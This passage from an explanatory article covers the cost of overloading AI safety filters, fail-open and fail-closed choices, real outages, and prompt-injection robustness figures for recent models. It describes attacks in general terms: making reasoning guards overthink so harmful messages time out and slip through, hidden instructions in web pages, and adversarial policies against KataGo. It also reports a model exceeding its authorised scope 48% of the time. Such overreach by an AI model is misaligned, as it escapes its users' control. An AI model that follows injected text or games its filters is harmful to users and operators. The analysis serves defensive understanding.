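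The table shows other cases at the same price and speed. The third row is QwQ-32B's average for the competition problems with a missing premise, and the last row is the limit Pipis and colleagues set.

| Case | Tokens | Cost | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, complete question | 1,226 | 1.2 cents | 12 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, premise missing | 3,246 | 3.2 cents | 32 seconds |
| QwQ-32B, harder question, premise missing | 10,242 | 10.2 cents | 1 minute 42 seconds |
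| Any model that reaches a 30,000-token budget | 30,000 | 30 cents | 5 minutes |

One user would hardly notice an extra 2 cents, though 20 seconds is a long wait in a conversation. A company that receives a million such questions a day would spend about $20,200 more each day. It would also need enough computers to write about 234 additional responses at once, around the clock. The extra cost would double at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million tokens.

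An attacker might cause such costs on purpose. Fan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kumar and colleagues showing that attackers can slow reasoning models by making them overthink. The attacker may need to send only a short message, while the operator pays for a long response. If the operator's computers are already busy, other users also have to wait, so overthinking can become a form of denial of service even if every response eventually ends. A reasoning guard can cause a similar delay.

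A token budget limits the length of each response, but it can cut off reasoning that is one step away from a solution as well as a loop. A larger budget would let that reasoning finish, but it would only prolong a loop. Because a reasoning model normally gives its answer after its reasoning, a forced stop may leave the user with nothing, even if the model has already written something useful. If a budget had stopped DeepSeek-R1 halfway through one of its 54-step responses, the user would have received no answer, although by about the second step the model had probably questioned whether the problem could be solved.

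## Can a filter for harmful content be overloaded?

Yes, but how easily depends on the kind of filter. Pattern rules, the simplest filters, can take years to process a short text if they are carelessly written. Reasoning guards, the most capable filters, can take far longer on some messages than on others of the same length. Classifiers have a much milder worst case because their work depends on message length. But even a fast filter can overload the people who work with it by raising more alarms than they can check.

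None of these failures requires an undecidable question. A filter that would eventually classify a message correctly may still delay every message queued behind it.

### How a short text can keep a pattern rule busy

A pattern rule flags text that has a certain form, such as 16 digits in a row, which might be a card number. Programmers usually write the form as a regular expression, a short formula in which an asterisk means "any number of the preceding item, including none". So `a*` matches any run of the letter a, and `(aa*)*` matches any number of groups made of one or more a's.

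Suppose a rule checks whether the whole text "aaab" fits `(aa*)*`. It doesn't, because nothing in the pattern matches a b. But many programs search by backtracking, which means trying one way to fit the text to the pattern and going back to try another if that fails. The three a's can form groups in four ways:

- aaa
- aa, a
- a, aa
- a, a, a

The program tries all four and fails at the b each time. Each additional a doubles the number of groupings, because a new group may or may not start there. A text with n a's has 2^(n − 1) groupings, which is more than 500 million for 30 a's. With 60 a's, a computer that tried a billion groupings per second would need about 18 years to report that the text doesn't fit.

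The problem is the search method, since anyone can see the answer at a glance. In 1968, Ken Thompson published a better algorithm that reads each character only once. It keeps a list of all the places in the pattern that the text so far could have led to, instead of trying one grouping at a time. When it gets to the b, no place on the list accepts it, so the search ends after 61 characters.

Many programs still backtrack because this makes it easier to offer extra features, such as a pattern that requires the same word to appear twice. Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed both the research on these slowdowns and the programs themselves. Many mainstream pattern-matching programs now have defences, though these don't always keep the matching time proportional to the length of the text. An attack works only if the program backtracks, the rule contains an ambiguous pattern,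 and the attacker's text reaches that rule. Almost none of the 35 papers in the review tested whether an attacker could exploit such a slowdown in a real system, so it is hard to tell how much damage attackers could do.

### The firewall rule that stopped Cloudflare

A pattern rule can also cause an outage without an attacker. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and its firewall checks that traffic against thousands of rules. On 2 July 2019, an engineer deployed a new rule to detect a common type of attack on websites. Graham-Cumming (2019) explains in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that the rule used up nearly all the processing power that Cloudflare's servers worldwide had for web traffic. Visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

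The critical part of the rule amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". A backtracking program needs 23 steps to match the text "x=x" and 555 steps if 20 x's follow the equals sign. If the text is 20 x's with no equals sign, it needs 4,067 steps to find that there is no match. This growth is much slower than the doubling in the earlier example, but the firewall was running the rule on traffic all over the world, and ordinary requests were enough to exhaust the processors.

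Cloudflare had deployed the rule in a test mode that records matches without blocking anything, but the firewall still had to use computing power to check for matches. People who say that a machine could just ignore a bad input often overlook this step.

Several safeguards also failed. A few weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a protection against excessive processor use while trying to make the firewall use less processing power. The automated tests checked whether rules blocked the right requests, but not how much processing they needed. Because Cloudflare's staff logged in through the same network, they had trouble reaching the control that would turn the firewall off.

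The engineers had ruled out an attack by 14:00, 18 minutes after the rule went live. Cloudflare stated in its first public notice, "This was not an attack (as some have speculated)". Graham-Cumming reported that the company would switch to a pattern-matching program with guaranteed running times.

### Why a classifier's cost has a ceiling

A classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't search through alternatives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion arithmetic operations per token. The estimate leaves out work that grows as the text gets longer, but that work also depends only on the number of tokens.

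An operator who limits messages to 10,000 tokens can therefore calculate in advance the most computation the classifier could need for any one message. Someone could still overload the classifier by sending a huge number of messages, confusing or not, as they could with any online service.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the company's classifiers for detecting requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the increase at about 1% for the 2026 version.

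Most of the saving comes from reusing work Claude already does. A small program called a probe multiplies the numbers Claude's layers produce by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a Google model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, roughly one twenty-thousandth of what the 4-billion-parameter model needs. A separate classifier examines the conversation only if the probe's score is high.

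Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, with the cost of the oldest set to 100:

| Design | Relative cost | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

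In a two-stage design, the amount of computation again depends partly on content, because suspicious messages get a second check. When Anthropic tried the probe on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage. If it had sent everything, the second stage would have needed about 18 times as much computation (1 / 0.055). An operator who had planned only for the average could run short of computers, but the computation needed would still have an upper limit.

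These classifiers also process Claude's answers, so a message that leads to a long answer requires more computation from them. A token budget for the main model limits this computation too.

### Why a reasoning guard's cost has none

The length of a message doesn't determine how much a reasoning guard writes about it. A 50-token message might lead to 50 tokens of analysis or 5,000, for the same reasons that an unanswerable question can make a reasoning model write at length. Unless the operator sets a token budget, the only firm limit is the amount of text the guard can handle at once.

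Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, measured how long various filters take. Two small classifiers needed an average of 0.04 and 0.08 seconds per harmless prompt. The researchers also used four general language models as filters, first with simple instructions and then with instructions to reason step by step:

| Model used as a filter | Simple instructions | Told to reason |
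|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Mistral Large | 1.3 seconds | 8.9 seconds |

The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells some of the filters in the comparison, so the large gap between classifiers and reasoning guards is more trustworthy than the ranking of products. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may be faster.

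The four models mostly scored higher on harmful prompts when told to reason. But all four scored lower than with simple instructions on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Gemini's score fell the most, from 0.963 to 0.821 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A guard that writes more may therefore be slower and raise more false alarms.

An average is also a poor guide to the worst case. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile text can severely delay reasoning guards. But unrelated puzzles lengthened the guards' output by at most 1.2 times, which suggests that a liar sentence would hardly slow them.

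The next table shows how the worst case changes when a text becomes twice as long.

| Filter | What the work depends on | Effect of doubling the length |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule with backtracking | The pattern and the text | About a million times the work for `(aa*)*`, going from 20 a's to 40 |
| Pattern rule with Thompson's method | The pattern's size and the text's length | Twice the work |
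| Typical classifier | The text's length | Two to four times the work |
| Reasoning guard | The text's length and the length of the analysis | No fixed relation, unless there is a budget |

### How a few slow checks delay everyone

A slow check matters most when other messages have to wait for it. Suppose a company runs 60 copies of a reasoning guard. Each copy writes 100 tokens per second and usually needs 50 tokens to reach a verdict, so a check usually takes 0.5 seconds. The 60 copies can then handle 60 / 0.5 = 120 checks per second. If 100 messages arrive per second, the company seems to have enough capacity.

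Now suppose that 1% of the messages lead to an analysis of 2,500 tokens, which takes 25 seconds. The average check then takes

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 25 = 0.745 seconds,

and capacity falls to 60 / 0.745, or about 80 checks per second. Since 100 messages still arrive every second, the queue grows by about 20 messages per second and never clears. After an hour, about 70,000 messages are waiting, and a new one has to wait about 14 and a half minutes. Most of the people in the queue sent perfectly ordinary messages.

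The queue would also remain after the slow messages stopped arriving. If they stopped after that hour, new messages would still keep the workers busy for five-sixths of their time, so clearing the backlog would take almost another hour and a half. It would take even longer if impatient users sent their messages again.

Slow checks on fewer than 1% of messages are enough to overload the filter. At 100 messages per second, the company can keep up only if the average check takes no more than 0.6 seconds. About four slow messages in every thousand, or one every two and a half seconds, would push the average past that limit.

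More workers would help, but the company would have to pay for them all the time in case slow messages arrive. It could also send only suspicious messages to the reasoning guard, as Anthropic does with its second classifier. Ordinary messages would then not wait behind slow ones, but suspicious messages could still delay one another.

### When most alarms are false

A filter can work quickly and still overload the people who review its alarms. Consider a service that receives 10 million requests per day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Both rates sound good, but they lead to these numbers:

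| | Requests per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 59,450 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,450 alarms, or about 16%, are real. Harmless requests are so much more common that the small fraction flagged by mistake outnumbers the harmful requests caught, even though the filter catches nearly all of them.

If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, the company needs about 250 people working eight hours a day, and they will spend 84% of their time on harmless requests. With only 200 reviewers, more than 11,000 alarms would be left over every day, so the reviewers would have to work faster or skip some. After seeing so many false alarms, they might also expect the next one to be false. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 84% of the time, but would dismiss every harmful request the filter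 had caught.

Detecting more of the harmful requests would barely change these proportions, because even if the filter caught all of them, only about 17% of alarms would be real. Reducing false positives helps far more. If the false-positive rate were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, about 66% of alarms would be real, and 60 people could review them all. An attacker who found a way to double the false-positive rate would add about 50,000 alarms per day without sending any harmful requests.

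Anthropic's figures suggest that low false-positive rates are possible. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the 2025 version of its classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could have been quite different. In a month-long test, the 2026 version flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's announcement describes this as the refusal rate for harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so false positives made up at most 0.05% of all queries.

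But even a false positive rate of 0.05% can be too high if harmful requests are very rare. Suppose that only 100 of the 10 million daily requests are for help with weapons and that the filter catches 95 of them. It would also flag about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests would be harmful. The company could block flagged requests automatically instead of having reviewers read them, but then about 5,000 harmless requests would go unanswered every day.

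### When the filter gives no verdict

One remedy for slow checks is a time limit. If the company with 60 workers stops any check that reaches 2 seconds, the average check takes 0.515 seconds and capacity rises to about 117 messages per second, which is enough to keep up. The limit has to be fairly short, because with a 10-second limit the company could handle only about 101 messages per second, barely more than the number that arrive.

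The time limit frees the worker but doesn't establish whether the message was harmful. At 100 messages per second, if 1% time out, the company has to decide what to do with 86,400 unclassified messages per day. If the filter fails open, it lets them all through, so an attacker can get a harmful message past it by making the message slow to check. If it fails closed, it blocks them all, including long contracts and complicated questions that needed more analysis. A time limit is still worthwhile because it keeps slow messages from holding up the rest of the queue, but the slow messages themselves may be wrongly allowed or wrongly blocked.

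The company could use a classifier to judge the messages that the guard didn't finish. Every message would then get a verdict with a predictable amount of compute, but the classifier would be judging the messages that were hardest for the guard, which is the more capable filter.

The better choice depends on what would happen next. Letting an unchecked comment through on a recipe website may do little harm, but if an AI assistant is about to transfer money, it is usually safer to wait. Cloudflare's engineers ended the 2019 outage by failing open. They turned the firewall off at 14:07 and back on worldwide at 14:52. For those 45 minutes, websites were available without its protection, although Cloudflare's other defences kept working.

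In November 2025, a different filter failed at Cloudflare, in a way no one had chosen. The company uses a classifier to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The classifier relies on a file that lists the features, or request characteristics, it considers. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that loaded it reserved memory for at most 200.

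According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions on 18 November filled the file with duplicate entries, pushing it over the limit. The newer version of the company's traffic software had no instructions for handling this error, so it crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set their websites to block bots also blocked many real visitors. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

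Traffic took about three hours to largely recover. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first some files were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This made engineers suspect an attack, as did the failure of Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate systems and had gone down by coincidence. Cloudflare later said that malicious activity had not caused the outage. After the engineers restored the correct file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the company's control panel for most of another hour.

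This could happen without any difficult message. The resources a classifier needs per message may be predictable, but it still depends on other programs and files. The 200-feature limit was a precaution against using too much memory, but it caused an outage because the software had no safe way to continue when a file exceeded it.

In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had changed how its systems handle such errors. If a new configuration file is unreadable, the software keeps using the last one that worked. If that file isn't available, the bot classifier fails open, meaning it lets traffic through unfiltered, because Cloudflare considers unfiltered traffic better than none. For other products, its engineers decided case by case whether to fail open or closed.

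Going back to the last working version is a good way to handle a faulty file, but it doesn't help when a reasoning guard can't finish checking a message. The message is new to the guard, so there is no earlier verdict to use.

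## Does greater capability make a system harder to manipulate?

Manipulating an AI system means giving it input chosen to make it act against the wishes of the people it works for. Attackers can do this to today's systems, but many people expect it to become harder as systems improve.

There are good reasons to expect a more capable system to be harder to manipulate. Suppose an assistant is asked to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to recommend a brand of kettle. A more capable assistant is better at inferring what its user wants, and someone who asks for a summary is unlikely to want a product recommendation. It can probably also recognise more kinds of manipulation, because its training text describes many kinds of fraud and hacking. Its developers can also collect the attacks that worked on earlier models and train the new one to resist them. Capability already helps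 with some other failures, such as endless loops, which are rarer in larger models.

OpenAI claims "substantial improvements in understanding user intent" for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The company tested whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The test measured overreach rather than manipulation, but a model that keeps to its user's intentions when a task is hard may well also do so when someone tries to manipulate it.

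### Would a superintelligence notice that it was being absurd?

Loosemore (2014) makes a bolder argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He was responding to researchers' worry that a superintelligent machine with the goal of making people happy might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore thinks this story contradicts itself, because the machine would be so intelligent that no one could stop it, yet it would believe that kindness might require forcing people into something they violently oppose. He points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this plan.

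Loosemore argues that such a machine would know that some of its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short for lack of computing power. It would therefore know that it sometimes reaches wrong conclusions. If its engineers told it that the drip was one of them, it could go ahead only by assuming that its own conclusions were beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He expects the machine to notice that this doctrine conflicts with what it knows, and to redesign itself to take much more context into account.

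Loosemore was writing about a machine's own bad plans, but his argument also applies to manipulation. If an attacker leads a capable system toward an absurd action, the system should take the absurdity as a warning, even if it doesn't recognise the trick. This would be a useful defence against some attacks, but it would not help much against an attacker who wants something ordinary, such as a payment to a different bank account.

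### Noticing and caring

A commenter in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replied that the researchers Loosemore criticises don't believe in the doctrine either. They think the machine would listen to its engineers and understand that they now regard its goal as a mistake. But it "just won't care", because the goal they gave it was to make people happy, not to do what its engineers want. Another commenter added that a machine would rewrite a goal for being mistaken only if it valued truth more than that goal.

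In the same discussion, Loosemore accepted that some planning methods would produce this behaviour. He argued that a machine built on them would behave incoherently throughout its development, so it would never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity.

The commenters are right that no action follows from the belief "This is not what my engineers meant" unless the machine also wants to do what they meant. Loosemore's answer is a prediction about which machines will become highly capable, which logic alone can't confirm or refute.

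The dispute shows why it helps to separate ability, which is what a system can do, from disposition, which is what it tends to do. A bank clerk may be very good at spotting forged signatures but accept them anyway because the bank pays her per transaction. Similarly, the language model o4-mini could find most of the flaws in Li and colleagues' mathematical problems but rarely mentioned them unless told to check. A more capable model might find more flaws and still not report them.

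### A flaw that success does not remove

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) proposes the Achilles Heel hypothesis, which is that a highly successful agent can still have weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. Casper defines an Achilles heel as a decision-making flaw that design or training can introduce, that persists over time, and that causes failures in rare situations but little or no harm in typical ones. Such a flaw could survive partly because developers are unlikely to correct a mistake that almost never appears.

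One of Casper's examples is a game with two boxes, A and B. A predictor has a copy of the agent's program, so it can work out which box the agent would choose. Before each round, it puts $3 in the box it expects the agent to reject and attaches a $1 charge to the box it expects the agent to choose. The agent can then choose a box or refuse to play.

Suppose that the agent follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action that would cause the best result. The boxes are already filled, so the agent treats their contents as fixed. If it thinks there is a probability p that the charge is in box A, it calculates:

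- Box A is worth 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p dollars.
- Box B is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 dollars.

The two values add up to $2 whatever p is, so at least one box seems to be worth $1 or more. The agent therefore plays and picks the box that looks better. The predictor has foreseen this choice, so the agent loses $1. The agent then reasons the same way and plays again, and after 1,000 rounds it has lost $1,000.

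The agent does the arithmetic correctly but ignores that the predictor's guess depends on how the agent reasons. An agent that asked which general policy would do best could refuse to play, or it could toss a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee and win $1 per round on average.

A perfect predictor is less far-fetched when the thing being predicted is software, because anyone who can download a model can run it privately and see how it responds before trying the same input on someone else's copy.

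Casper hypothesizes only that a successful system may still have such flaws, not that every capable system has one. Casper also sees no inherent reason to expect an advanced AI to follow a single decision theory in every situation. The box game shows that a capable agent could have a stable, damaging flaw, but not how common such flaws are in real systems.

### How a weak player beat the best Go program

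Go provides a test because its best programs play far better than people. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture groups of the opponent's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, which researchers measure in visits per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but couldn't see the network's internal numbers. It soon learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the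 attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained the attacker again, and it found a different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often predicts a loss only one move before the capture. It lost 97.3% of games when using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players.

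More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 82% of games with a million visits per move and 72% with ten million. Each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on expensive home computers.

The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, who easily avoid its trap. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone.

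KataGo's rating describes its average performance against opponents who are trying to play good Go. An attacker cares about worst-case performance, which is how a system does on the inputs it handles worst. If a system fails on one input in a billion, ordinary users will hardly ever see it fail, but an attacker who has found that input can make it fail every time.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that occur during the ring attack. This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a new version, even when that version used only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

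In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. They wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would avoid and that no one can reliably beat with an attacker trained with little compute, but they did not require perfect play.

For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, so KataGo trained against a new version of the attack each time. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but lost to new ones. The table shows results from both research groups. All the attacks in it use the ring trick except the one marked "new trick", which leads KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

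| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, before any repair | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, new trick | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the version of KataGo it defeated. To a human, the new ring attacks look much like the old ones and are no harder to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea behind them.

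The third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make a large ring hard to detect. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this program was just short of superhuman, and the original ring attack still worked against it.

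With the repairs, attackers won less often and needed more computation per win. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take an impractical amount of computation.

In a 2025 conference paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two network designs and cut the probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 games recorded by Wang and colleagues, so the result doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it. Most repaired versions of KataGo also did well against old attacks.

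People can also beat KataGo by playing well, if they get a head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a series against it two games to one that July, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. An AI analysis of the deciding game never put his chance of winning below 95%. This was an ordinary defeat that a Go program could predict, unlike the ring attacks, in which KataGo rated its own win as near certain.

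Unlike a language model, KataGo can't read an article about the ring attack or consider whether its opponent is trying to trick it. We therefore can't use its defeats to estimate how often a modern assistant will fall for a hidden instruction, but they do show that a system with superhuman ability can still make mistakes that amateurs would avoid.

### How often prompt injection works now

The best current evidence on language models comes from system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which compares models from several companies on one benchmark. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28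 scenarios that involve coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures support the optimistic view for Anthropic's models, since the newer Opus is clearly harder to manipulate. But OpenAI's newer model was barely more robust than its predecessor. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to explain by capability alone, because both were among the strongest models of mid-2026. Anthropic helped design the benchmark and published the results, so it would be good to see other groups confirm the ranking.

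Comparing versions of one model doesn't give a clear answer either. Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, was also the most robust on this benchmark, but it did worst in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The differences are small, and the ranking apparently depends on the test.

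The success rate also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, even though it could reason at length before acting. Against Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of coding attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. The coding figures don't show that Opus 4.8 was easier to manipulate than Opus 4.6, since developers make their tests harder over time. Anthropic replaced an earlier benchmark because its models had almost reached the top score.

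The most striking improvement is in web browsing. Professional testers hijacked Opus 4.8 in about 31% of cases before safeguards were added. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. If that test included safeguards, part of the improvement is due to them rather than to the model itself.

A test with no failures also doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, a true failure rate of 2.3% would still produce no failures about 5% of the time, because 0.977^129 is about 0.05. Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

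### Why a low rate per attempt may not be enough

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

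Real attempts are rarely independent. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the measured rates.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
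| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack works 10% of the time in half of all situations and never works in the other half, the average rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts will succeed in about 99% of situations. The true figure is 50%, because no number of attempts helps in the other half. Repeating an identical attempt may also be useless if a model always gives the same response to the same input.

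The formula can also predict too few successes. If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts have a better chance than the first. An operator can counter this by blocking anyone who keeps trying, but only if the operator notices the failed attempts and can tell that they come from the same person.

An attacker can try many targets at once instead of repeatedly attacking one. If a million people ask their assistants to summarise a page with a hidden instruction, the attacker gets a million attempts from one piece of text. At a success rate of 0.2%, 2,000 assistants would follow the instruction on average, though one instruction may work far more often than another. This might not matter much if the assistants only recommend an unwanted kettle, but it would if they make unauthorised bank transfers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1%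 success rate for an attacker who adjusts to the defences as a meaningful risk.

### Is it capability or training?

When a new model resists more attacks than its predecessor, greater capability is only one possible reason, because developers also train each new model specifically to resist manipulation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model break its own rules, and mentions new safety training techniques in the same sentence. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary a model's size or reasoning time while keeping its safety training the same.

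Safety training can make a model much harder to manipulate without making it any larger. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model against an attacker model that was learning at the same time. The researchers then tested it with three established attack methods that adapt to the model they target. The training reduced the methods' success rates from 45.0% to 7.2%, from 48.8% to 10.0%, and from 61.6% to 25.3%.

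Greater capability can even create new openings for attackers. A more capable model can understand disguised messages that a weaker filter misses. People also usually give it more tasks, so an attacker who takes control of it may gain access to email, files or money.

Better AI also helps attackers. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and analyse games. But Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited its weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them.

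## How can a system set an input aside safely?

Even the best models sometimes follow a hostile input, so designers also need ways to set an input aside before it does harm. But if a system ignores an input because of its content, some component has to process that content first, and the input may harm that component.

### A checker for the checker

Suppose a shop's AI assistant sometimes gets stuck on confusing emails. The shop adds a checker that reads each email first and predicts whether the assistant will get stuck, but a confusing email may make the checker get stuck instead. A second checker could predict which emails the first will get stuck on, but it would have to read them too. Hofstadter's Crab had this problem when he gave his record player a computer that examined every record. However many checkers the shop adds, the first one to read an email has no other checker to protect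 it.

A timer ends this regress by stopping the checker after ten seconds. The email can't affect the timer, because the timer never processes the email's contents. A limit on memory works the same way. So does a limit on length, because a program can count an email's characters without interpreting them.

The drawback, familiar from the halting problem, is that the timer can't distinguish a checker in an endless loop from one that needs another second. The system also has to deal with the email it didn't finish checking without interpreting it, for example by moving it to a separate folder. British air traffic control had no automatic step of this kind in August 2023, and one flight plan disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people.

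### The flight plan that stopped two computers

NATS (En Route), or NERL, manages air traffic over the United Kingdom. Before a flight, the airline submits a plan that lists waypoints, which are named points along the route. Eurocontrol, a European organisation that coordinates air traffic, adds further waypoints and sends the plan to NERL. NERL's software then finds the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it to the controllers.

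On 28 August 2023, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan followed all the rules. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened next:

1. The software found the waypoint where the flight would enter UK airspace and began looking for the one where it would leave.
2. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them, and it accepted only waypoints from the airline's original plan.
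3. The third candidate was Deauville, in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake, in North Dakota.
4. The software therefore calculated that the plane would leave UK airspace long before entering it. Since this made no sense, it disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers.
5. The backup computer took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and also disconnected itself.

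All this took about 20 seconds. Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 per hour, while the software typically handled 800 per hour at busy times. The controllers' system held data for the next four hours of flights, but the data became less accurate as flights changed speed or route. NERL therefore limited the number of flights, first to 360 per hour and two hours later to 30.

The same plan also stopped the software each time it was restarted. A separate program, the message switch, queued incoming plans and removed each one only after the flight plan software had finished with it. The software never finished with this one, so the switch sent it again at every reconnection.

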